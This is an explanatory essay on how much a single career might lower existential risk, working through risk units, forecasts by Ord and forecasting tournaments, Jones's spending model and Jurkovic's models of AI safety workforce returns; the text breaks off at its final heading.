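# How Much Can One Career Reduce Existential Risk? The Estimates and the 0.1 Percentage Point Figure

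## What does it mean to say that one career cuts existential risk by 0.1 percentage points?

Existential risk is the chance that humanity will go extinct or suffer some other permanent, drastic loss of its potential. The causes usually considered most likely are advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, with asteroids and supervolcanoes considered much less likely. A small research field studies these dangers. Many of its people come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and some of them choose their careers to lower existential risk. Estimates of how much one such career can reduce the risk run from far below one chance in a million to 0.1 percentage points, which is one chance in a thousand, and beyond. People have used the 0.1 figure to measure quite different things, and whether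 it is a modest amount depends on which one they mean.

### Which catastrophes count

Extinction is the simplest case, and a very demanding standard. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda has pointed out that it requires killing everyone, including farmers in Australia, submarine crews and people in bunkers.

An existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition includes both extinction and any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that Ord would count a disaster from which humanity never truly recovers, even if some people survive. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would plausibly qualify too.

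A global catastrophe, by contrast, is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may be able to recover. The influenza of 1918–19 killed over 3% of the world's population, and civilisation carried on. Disasters of this size are more likely than existential ones, and a person could spend forty years making them rarer while barely changing existential risk. Bostrom has raised the possibility that a smaller catastrophe might prompt the survivors to build better safeguards against existential ones, though he claimed only that the direction of the effect is unclear (quoted by a commenter in the discussion under Jordan Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, 2022). So there is no fixed rate for converting lives saved from ordinary pandemics into percentage points of existential risk.

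Writers often confuse these terms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, reports Ord's overall estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, although Ord's figure also covers collapses that leave survivors. The same passage gives a 5% forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus, which concerns extinction or near-extinction. Different definitions may explain some of the gap between 5% and 17%. The *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) warns that most of the estimates within a category "are not of exactly the same thing", since some concern extinction and others existential catastrophe, and they cover different periods.

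### Points, basis points and microdooms

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 20% without one person's work and 19.9% with it. The 20% is called the baseline risk. The absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 0.1 divided by 20, or 0.5%. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the general formulas in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. A relative reduction of *f* takes a risk *r* to (1 − *f*) × *r*, while an absolute reduction of *f* takes it to *r* − *f*.

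People measure these small absolute reductions in basis points or microdooms. A basis point, a term from finance, is 0.01 percentage points. A microdoom, the unit used in the forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, is a one-in-a-million absolute change in existential risk.

| Absolute cut (percentage points) | As a probability | Basis points | Microdooms | Relative cut from a 20% baseline |
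|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0005% |

"A 0.1% reduction" could mean a relative or an absolute reduction. If existential risk starts at 20%, a relative reduction of 0.1% lowers it by 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the 0.1-point absolute reduction.

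80,000 Hours suggests that 10,000 talented young people who devoted their careers to these risks could achieve "something like a 1% reduction", and that each would thereby save 1,000 lives in the present generation. If the 1% is absolute, each person accounts for one microdoom on average. But one percentage point of 10 billion people is 100 million lives, or 10,000 per career, which is ten times the stated figure. Saving 1,000 lives each would fit a total reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or a tenth of a microdoom per person.

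The size of a risk also limits how large a reduction anyone can claim. Ord's rough estimates for the next 100 years, which 80,000 Hours reproduces, put the risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove 1% of it. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and the same cut would remove 3% of that. His figure for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, so one person would have to eliminate the entire risk to reduce it by 0.1 points. 80,000 Hours leans higher and finds it hard to put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century below 0.3%. At 0.3%, a 0.1-point cut would remove a third of the risk, which is still a lot for one person. For natural pandemics, a 0.1-point cut is impossible on Ord's estimate, because the total risk is only 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 points.

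Cutting AI risk by 0.1 percentage points cuts total existential risk by somewhat less, because a world that avoids an AI catastrophe can still suffer another. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* treats the catastrophes as independent, so cutting any single risk reduces total risk by the size of that cut multiplied by the chance that no other existential catastrophe happens. If the other risks total 8%, a 0.1-point cut in AI risk lowers total risk by 0.092 points; if they total 50%, it lowers total risk by 0.05 points. A commenter reasonably doubted that the risks are independent, since something like humanity's ability to recover from a collapse would affect several of them at once.

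### A cut in expectation

Nobody will ever watch existential risk go from 20% to 19.9%. The catastrophe will happen or it won't. A claim about one career is therefore a claim about expected reduction: the average fall in risk over all the ways the career might turn out, as someone could judge it beforehand. In symbols it is simply

expected reduction = P(catastrophe without the person's work) − P(catastrophe with it).

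Two very different careers can have the same expected reduction in existential risk. If catastrophe is certain unless someone finds a particular fix, a researcher with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it lowers the risk from 100% to 99.9%. An inspector whose diligence is sure to lower a 20% risk to 19.9% also cuts existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. Over a thousand worlds like their own, each would prevent one catastrophe on average.

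Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, hopes that work on existential risk will turn out to resemble an aviation inspector's job. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airliners can land on the remaining engine, so a pilot who skips refresher training will probably never crash as a result. The training still lowers the chance of a crash a little. A well-designed system never depends on one person to prevent a disaster, since that would be a single point of failure. Lewis doesn't think existential risks are yet as unlikely as plane crashes.

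Most real careers would mix the two pictures. Say that a career has a 90% chance of changing nothing, a 9% chance of cutting risk by 0.1 points and a 1% chance of cutting it by 9.1 points. The expected reduction is 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 9.1 = 0.1 points, and nearly all of it sits in the 1% case. A person could believe every number in that sum and still expect, correctly, to retire without having made any difference. Taylor makes a similar point about AI safety research: most of its expected value probably lies outside the median scenario, so the work will tend to look less impressive in hindsight. (Any chance that the work raises the risk goes into the same average, with a minus sign.)

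### Over what period?

A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without a time period. Ord's figures cover the next 100 years, while Nanda writes of "my lifetime". In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each respondent received one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and only one of the three set a limit of 100 years.

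Thorstad shows how much it can matter whether a reduction applies to the risk per century or the risk over all time. If the risk in each century is *r*, the risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. At a steady 10% per century, humanity has a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 0.003% chance of lasting a hundred. Thorstad criticises a passage in which Bostrom treats a cut of one millionth of one percentage point as tiny. Bostrom's scenario lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even that small a chance of surviving the whole period at a constant level of risk, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many effective altruists think it is above 10% now. A tiny reduction in the risk over all time can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk in every century, including centuries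 that nobody alive today can do much about.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the rate of risk is constant. A commenter replying to Thorstad instead proposed a model with ten dangerous centuries, each with a 10% chance of extinction, followed by a risk of only one in a million per century. The commenter gave this kind of model at least a 5% chance of being right, and pointed to space colonisation as one way humanity might become safer. Thorstad has argued elsewhere against relying on such a "time of perils".

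The model can convert a risk reduction over one period into a reduction over another. Someone who cuts this century's risk from 10% to 9.9% raises the chance of getting through all ten dangerous centuries from 34.87% to 34.91%, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points this century becomes about 0.04 points over the whole dangerous period. If the risk were 10% in every century forever, the same work would delay catastrophe on average but leave the all-time risk unchanged. A century is the more sensible unit for a career because it's roughly the span that one person's work might predictably affect.

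### Compared with what?

The "without" in the formula above means without this particular person. Other people will still work on these problems and funders will still pay them, so the baseline has to include everything they would have done anyway. One participant in a forum discussion of these estimates expected about $100 billion to go into reducing existential risk over the next century regardless, and saw any personal effort as an addition to that.

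It also matters who would have taken the job. If an equally good candidate was next in line, the person who got it has changed very little, however important the work. This is what economists and effective altruists mean by a counterfactual effect, and it is awkward to measure. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania lets 30% of a new researcher's contribution count as additional. At that rate, work that cuts risk by 0.1 points would earn the person who does it 0.03 points, or 300 microdooms. The student calls the 30% a judgment call and found no measurements to replace it. (The post now carries a correction of two other inputs, and the student warns that more may be wrong.)

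### Where the figure comes from

There appears to be no original source for the claim that one career cuts existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, such as a well-known paper that derives the figure for an ordinary career. Few calculations of any kind exist for a single career. The Pennsylvania student searched for earlier attempts and reported finding only Taylor's, though that search missed at least the microdooms post.

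The nearest thing to an explicit claim appears in the comments on a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay by Nanda, where commenters debated whether an individual could make any difference to human survival. One of them put the probabilities at "the order of 10^-3 to 10^-8", which is a range from 0.1 percentage points down to a hundred thousand times less, but gave no derivation for either end. Another comment includes a guess that one person's share in finding solutions might be one part in a thousand, at the high end of another wide range. That share is not itself a reduction in risk. A thousandth of a complete solution to a 10% risk would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the 0.1 point figure.

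The prominent 0.1% figure in Nanda's essay is a baseline risk. Nanda wanted a simpler way to introduce people to effective altruism, without philosophical claims about the far future. Nanda argued that two beliefs would be enough to justify most of the movement's practical conclusions: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within one's lifetime, and that biology has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. To support the second, Nanda pointed to COVID-19, which killed some 15 million people and showed how badly prepared the world was, and to the prospect that an accident, terrorists or a war might release an engineered pathogen far worse than any natural one. Nanda called 0.1% a reasonable lower bound and admitted to having thought much less about biology than about AI.

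Several readers objected that the baseline risk doesn't show how much one career can reduce it. One wrote that what matters is the chance that your own efforts make a marginal difference, which is vastly lower. Another said that advocates have to show they can meaningfully reduce the 1%. Nanda accepted this as fair pushback and guessed that the movement, with all its people and resources, could reduce the risk by perhaps a tenth. At the 1% floor for AI, the entire movement would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points.

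Ord's estimates of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, for climate change and for other environmental damage are also baselines. Lewis reports hearing people say that they put some risk at only 1 in 1,000, so working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager (a bet on a minute chance of a vast reward). Lewis answers that 1 in 1,000 is far too large for that worry, and that people sensibly guard against one-in-a-million dangers every day. People who say this also mistake the size of the risk for their own chance of averting it. Someone who removes a thousandth of a 1-in-1,000 risk reduces existential risk by one in a million, or one microdoom.

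Elsewhere, 0.1 is the amount of risk reduction that a given sum of money would buy. One commenter under Nanda's essay supposed, for the sake of argument, that an extra 0.1% probability of averting extinction would cost $100 billion. Spread over seven generations of 8 billion people, that comes to about $1,780 per life. Someone else put the cost of the same 0.1% at under $10 billion. A third person thought the next $10 billion might well buy a full 1%, with far smaller gains from the money after that. The 80,000 Hours estimate falls in the middle, at over 1% for $100 billion, or up to $10 billion for each 0.1 points. Linch, a forum writer, considers the same question in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, pricing risk by the basis point. All of these are guesses about what large programmes could do. Ten billion dollars would pay many salaries, and the price alone doesn't show how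 much any one employee adds. The same is true of the 0.1 points that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley attribute to a package of US government spending.

Estimating one person's effect from a baseline risk takes at least two more numbers: the fraction of the risk that everyone together can remove, and the person's share of that reduction. Nanda's comments include both, though Nanda admitted to making up the number of people. If the baseline is the 0.1% risk from biology and a movement of 10,000 people removes a tenth of it, the average effect per person is one in a hundred million, or a hundredth of a microdoom. The blogger Holden Karnofsky used the same size in a thought experiment about one person's choices in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good*, where a "tiny decrease in extinction risk" is 1% of 1% of 1% of 1%. With Nanda's best guess of a 10 to 20%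 risk from AI, the same calculation gives one or two microdooms per person, compared with 1,000 in the claim about a career.

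## How much risk could all efforts together remove?

One career cannot reduce existential risk by more than all human efforts together could still reduce it. Published estimates of the risk differ more than twentyfold, and very few people have tried to estimate how much of it could be eliminated by research, policy and precautions.

### How large is the risk?

Ord's estimate of a one in six total existential risk over the next 100 years is one philosopher's judgement. Ord warns that each figure behind it could easily be three times higher or lower, which turns the 1 in 10 for AI into a range from about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a topic, and couldn't tell what the AI figure includes, such as whether it covers AI systems that faithfully obey a power-hungry owner. Shulman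 and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that the AI figure is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 multiplied by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued for months and could win money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster.

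The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, where the experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For nuclear war, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%. The superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens was 0.01%. By the superforecasters' estimates, a person who eliminated the extinction risks from both nuclear war and engineered pathogens would reduce the total risk by less than 0.1 percentage points.

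Part of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no link between accuracy on those questions and views about long-term risk, so the track record doesn't yet favour either side.

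People who work on these risks professionally give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Most of them presumably chose the work because they already thought the danger was large. AI researchers in general are less alarmed, but in the large survey mentioned earlier (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart), between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, still gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

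The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, from a survey in May and June 2026. It covers catastrophes in which more than 10% of people die within five years. This includes disasters from which humanity would recover, but excludes a loss of control to machines in which no one dies. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 2%. If AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate is 10% for AI-related catastrophes and 15% for catastrophes from any cause.

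The table shows what share of each long-term risk estimate a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove. The last column is based on the assumption, made only for illustration, that half the risk is removable.

| Estimate | Baseline risk | 0.1 points as a share of the risk | As a share of the removable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI | 0.38% | 26% | 53% |
| Superforecasters, extinction from any cause | 1% | 10% | 20% |
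| Tournament experts, extinction from AI | 3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Tournament experts, extinction from any cause | 6% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe from AI | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe from any cause | 16.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| AI safety leaders, extinction or disempowerment | 25% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Forecasts like these normally account for the safety work the forecaster expects. A forecaster who expects governments and laboratories to avert five percentage points of risk has already subtracted those five points. This makes the forecasts convenient for someone choosing a career, because they roughly describe the risk that remains after everyone else has done their part. But they are probably too low as a ceiling on what all efforts together could remove. The risk would be higher if nobody did anything, and none of these surveys included a question about that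 scenario.

### Worlds that effort cannot change

If the baseline risk is 25%, an existential catastrophe happens in 25 of every hundred possible versions of the coming century. A given programme can't reduce risk in the other 75, because they are safe with or without it. It may also be unable to help in some of the 25, perhaps because nobody could have found a way to control advanced AI in the time available, or because rival states would have ignored every warning. If 15 are lost regardless, even a programme that worked perfectly could prevent catastrophe only in the remaining ten, which would reduce the risk from 25% to 15%.

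A higher estimate of existential risk therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one career can reduce it more. Someone who puts the risk at 95%, but thinks 94 of those percentage points are unavoidable, believes that all efforts together could remove at most one point. The same limit applies for someone who puts the total risk at 1%.

The odds of catastrophe (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) give a simple way to put this in a formula. If some piece of work lowers the odds by a small fraction *e*, a risk of *p* falls by about

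*e* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Cutting a risk by 0.1 percentage points takes a 0.4% reduction in the odds if the risk is 50%, about 10% if it is 1%, and nearly as much if it is 99%.

The formula assumes that the outcome is equally open to influence in every possible world, which may well be wrong. A survey answer of 50% could mean that the outcome is finely balanced, so a little extra work could change it. The same answer could also mean that the problem is either easy or hopeless and the forecaster can't tell which, in which case no amount of work would change the outcome.

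### A model with a removable share

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gives the removable part of the risk its own symbol. In Jones's model the chance that AI causes extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove. Each of N people spends x, and α measures how effective the spending is. However much they spend, the risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀.

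In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, half of which can be removed. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and each further year's worth would eliminate half of what remained of it. If only the lives of people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. For comparison, Jones puts the economic cost of the US response to COVID-19 at about 4% of GDP. The ten years of spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a cut of a third of a percentage point.

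Working backwards through the same formula gives a cost of about a third of one year's GDP for a 0.1 percentage point cut in risk, or around $9 trillion for the United States.

The result depends heavily on how much of the risk spending can remove. If it can remove only a fifth, a country's best policy is to spend 5.9% of GDP a year on AI safety for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.93%, a reduction of less than 0.1 percentage points. If it can remove four-fifths, the best policy is to spend 20.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.39%.

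In Jones's model, the best policy is to spend nothing if the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its value in the main case, or if the initial risk is only 0.1%. Jones ran the model with ten million random combinations of the inputs, and about a third of them led to zero spending. The main case assumes that half the risk is removable and also assumes how effective the money is, and Jones tries almost the whole range of possible values for both. The model is more useful for showing what follows from a belief about the removable share than for estimating that share.

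### What specific programmes might achieve

Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could fund, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They project that the whole package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they don't claim a 0.1-point cut in existential risk.

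For a baseline, they combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the rate is constant. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove roughly a twentieth of the decade's risk. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, and a cut of that size would remove more than a quarter.

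Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 percentage point figure only briefly. They ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like this one, which differ in whatever people are now uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and for $400 billion it may be. But the thought experiment only restates 0.1 percentage points as a count of worlds, so it gives a reader who doubted the number little reason to believe it. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than the chapter has room for.

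How far the package would cut existential risk depends on which catastrophes it prevented. On Ord's figures, an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is a fiftieth as likely as a full-scale nuclear war. If the whole 0.1-point cut in catastrophic risk came from preventing nuclear wars, existential risk would fall by about 0.002 points, or 20 microdooms. The reduction would be somewhat larger if a nuclear war could also leave humanity more exposed to later dangers. If the whole cut came from AI, existential risk might fall by nearly the full 0.1 points, because Shulman and Thornley use Ord's existential estimate as their figure for AI catastrophe. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion would go to biological risks and no more than about $10 billion each to nuclear weapons and AI.

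The effects of separate measures don't add up. In one of their examples, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and any such outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes existential. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but both together would remove only 0.75, because the second halves a risk that the first has already halved. Anyone who estimates a project's effect without accounting for what others are doing will therefore tend to overstate it.

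Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate a much smaller reduction, but in extinction risk itself. Their programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion for a century of protection. The World Bank had suggested that such improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also apply the 20% to ordinary bioterrorism and biological warfare, but they assume a relative cut of only 1% in extinction risk, because anyone who built a pathogen capable of ending humanity would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

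They apply that 1% to three very different baselines:

- An informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. A 1% relative cut removes 0.02 percentage points, or 200 microdooms.
- A second estimate takes the chance that research on dangerous pathogens starts a pandemic, through an accident or deliberate misuse, and supposes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential. The risk per century is then between 1.6 and 80 in a million, and the programme removes between 0.016 and 0.8 microdooms.
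- The third extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, and gives between 50 and 140 in a million per century. The programme removes between 0.5 and 1.4 microdooms.

A worldwide programme that ran for a hundred years would thus remove a fifth of 0.1 percentage points of risk on the most alarming baseline, and about a thousandth of 0.1 points or less on the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the two lower baselines are conservative, because historical data can't reflect how much easier new technology might make it to build a weapon. They also expect some ways of reducing extinction risk to be far cheaper than improving health systems in general. Their result shows that a very large and sensible public health programme could have a tiny effect on extinction risk, but it doesn't rule out a large effect for a specialist who works on the worst pathogens.

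### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Some recent studies have asked people how much safeguards would help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

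The experts then imagined the same situation with two safeguards. AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into giving forbidden help. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would by law have to screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards in place, the median fell to 0.4%. They removed about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly nine-tenths of the risk AI had added.

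*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, first assuming that nobody adds new protections and then assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They could read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over three rounds. Under the second assumption, the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 16.6% to 7% for competition between AI developers, and by 8 points to 9% for misaligned AI. No risk fell below 5%.

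These removable shares look very large, at around half or more, but they apply to disasters thousands of times smaller than extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. They deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, so the experts did not all have the same policies in mind. They also point out that the biggest risks may have fallen furthest simply because they had further to fall. And someone who imagines a world with good safeguards may also imagine a world that is more careful in other ways, and so credit the safeguards with too much of the reduction.

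Millett and Snyder-Beattie cut their estimate of effectiveness from 20% to 1% when they moved from ordinary outbreaks to extinction. The same twentyfold discount would shrink the two-thirds reduction in the biosecurity forecasts to about 3%. That may be too harsh, since screening DNA orders can stop someone from making a pathogen, while better hospitals help only once people are ill. Still, these forecasts alone don't support the claim that half of extinction risk is removable.

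### What one person would have to do to match a programme

If $400 billion of government spending reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, anyone who claims the same for a single career needs to explain how one person could do it. The person could help bring about the spending programme. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate is that the whole package would reduce the risk by 0.5 points, so someone who increased the US government's chance of adopting it by 20 percentage points would reduce the risk by 0.1 points in expectation. On their more cautious estimate of 0.1 points, the same person would have to take adoption from impossible to certain.

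An official or campaigner who raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point would reduce the risk by 0.001 to 0.005 percentage points, or 10 to 50 in a million. Even that remarkable career would achieve at most a twentieth of the 0.1 percentage point figure. The effect on existential risk would probably be smaller, and smaller still if the package would have passed a few years later anyway.

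The person might instead achieve something that the programme's money could not easily buy. A technical discovery can be cheap to make and almost free to copy. Shulman and Thornley's package also spends little on AI, which Ord and both groups in the tournament rated as a bigger danger than nuclear war or engineered pathogens. The share of the removable risk that a discovery must eliminate to reach 0.1 percentage points depends heavily on the baseline. If the risk from AI is 1% and half of it is removable, as in Jones's main case, the share is a fifth. If the risk is 25% and half of it is removable, the share is one part in 125, which is still almost 1% of all that humanity could do about the problem.

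## What is one person's share of a whole field's effect?

Most estimates of how much one career can reduce a risk start from a whole field. Someone guesses how much everyone working on the risk will together reduce it, then divides by the number of people. Nearly all published calculations of this kind concern AI safety, the field that tries to prevent disasters from advanced AI.

*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* presents an early version, an online calculator based on a method by Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. The user enters the total existential risk from AI (allowing for all the safety work that people will do), the share of that risk that a safety community twice as large would avert, and the size of the community when dangerous systems arrive. The calculator multiplies the first two numbers and divides by the third to get one person's effect. With a 10% risk,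 a 5% share and 5,000 people, the result is 0.1 × 0.05 / 5,000 = 0.000001, or one microdoom.

The calculator's makers expected its answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. One reader remarked that there were now two confusing numbers instead of one. Another thought the eventual size of the community is a poor guide to one person's share, because early work is worth the most per person and adding people doesn't always speed work up. The reply was that a community that ends up larger has probably been larger all along, and that the error should be less than a factor of ten.

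### Logarithmic and linear returns

Nikola Jurkovic's 2023 forum post on microdooms contains a more explicit model. Jurkovic supposes that a workforce of 100,000 would cut existential risk from AI by 20 percentage points, compared with no workforce at all, and that the returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the workforce removes the same number of points. A workforce of *n* people then reduces the risk by

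R(n) = 0.2 × ln n / ln 100,000.

This comes to zero for a single person and to the full 0.2 for 100,000 people. The effect of adding one more person is the slope of the curve:

0.2 / (n × ln 100,000).

Jurkovic estimated that the field had 350 people. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so one more person would reduce the risk by 0.2 / (350 × 11.5), or just under 50 microdooms (Jurkovic gives 49). That is about a twentieth of 0.1 percentage points.

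The result depends little on the assumption that the ideal workforce is 100,000 people. One more person would be worth 35 microdooms if the ideal workforce were 10 million, and 62 if it were 10,000. The assumed maximum reduction of 20 percentage points matters much more, because the result is proportional to it. Jurkovic calls the models extremely naive and assumes that AI risk starts above 20%. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put extinction risk from AI at 3%. If half of that is removable, the most that any workforce could achieve is 1.5 points, and one more person would be worth fewer than four microdooms instead of 50.

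Cotton-Barratt has made a decent argument that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. For example, a problem might take anywhere from one person to 100,000 to solve, with the number needed equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Growing from 10 people to 100 would then be as likely to bring success as growing from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step takes a thousand times as many recruits.

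Jurkovic's model has a problem at the start of its curve. Each tenfold increase in the number of people working on AI safety removes four percentage points of existential risk, which implies that the first ten people removed four points between them and the first 350 removed about ten. Someone who doubts that the field has already achieved this much should also doubt the 50 microdooms, since both numbers come from the same curve. The model gives 0.1 percentage points for one more person only when the field has about 17 people.

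In the linear model, Jurkovic assumes that future growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that every newcomer contributes equally. Each newcomer would then reduce the risk by 0.1 / 9,650, or about 10 microdooms. Jurkovic concluded that on every model one additional professional reduces the risk by at least one microdoom.

### How many people work on AI safety now?

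The field is now much larger than 350 people. 80,000 Hours' older problem profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites a 2025 count of 1,100, but calls it a likely undercount because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours itself estimates "a few thousand" people. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a 2026 forum post, puts the number at about 2,000, based on several separate conversations.

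These figures are rough, and the boundary of the field is unclear. People at two of the organisations in the 2025 count corrected it in opposite directions. One said their centre had about 18 full-time technical staff, not the 10 in the count. The other said perhaps a quarter of their institute's 25 people worked on the relevant risks. A researcher at an ordinary university who spends half the week on safety may not appear in any count.

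The table reruns the logarithmic model with different headcounts and leaves Jurkovic's other assumptions alone.

| People in the field | Risk already removed (points) | Average per person (microdooms) | One more person (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (Jurkovic's input) | 10.2 | 291 | 50 |
| 1,100 (the 2025 count) | 12.2 | 111 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 13.2 | 66 | 8.7 |
| 3,000 ("a few thousand") | 13.9 | 46 | 5.8 |
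| 10,000 | 16.0 | 16 | 1.7 |

With 3,000 people in the field, one more is worth about 6 microdooms instead of 50. A newcomer's value is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so an estimate published in 2023 can be too high by a factor of eight or nine three years later because people read such posts and moved into the field.

If Jurkovic's original line still holds, a newcomer is worth 10 microdooms whether the field has 350 people or 3,000, because a straight line has no diminishing returns. But that line ended at a workforce nearly 29 times the size of the field at the time. If the same 10-point cut now requires the present field to grow by the same multiple, from 3,000 people to about 86,000, each newcomer is worth only 1.2 microdooms. If 10,000 people would still be enough and the full 10 points still lie ahead, the figure rises to 14. A linear model needs new assumptions every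 time the field grows, and the result depends mostly on those assumptions.

Returns might also fall more slowly than a logarithm implies. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, assumes logarithmic returns to its grants by default, but used a flatter curve to model spending on the charities that GiveWell recommends, which mostly work on global health. On that curve, a tenfold increase in spending divides the value of the next dollar by about 2.4, compared with 10 on a logarithmic curve. If AI safety followed the flatter curve, growth from 350 people to 3,000 would reduce Jurkovic's 50 microdooms to 22. But a curve for global health spending is weak evidence about AI research, and neither curve is based on measurements of how much safety researchers have reduced the risk.

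### Average and marginal effects

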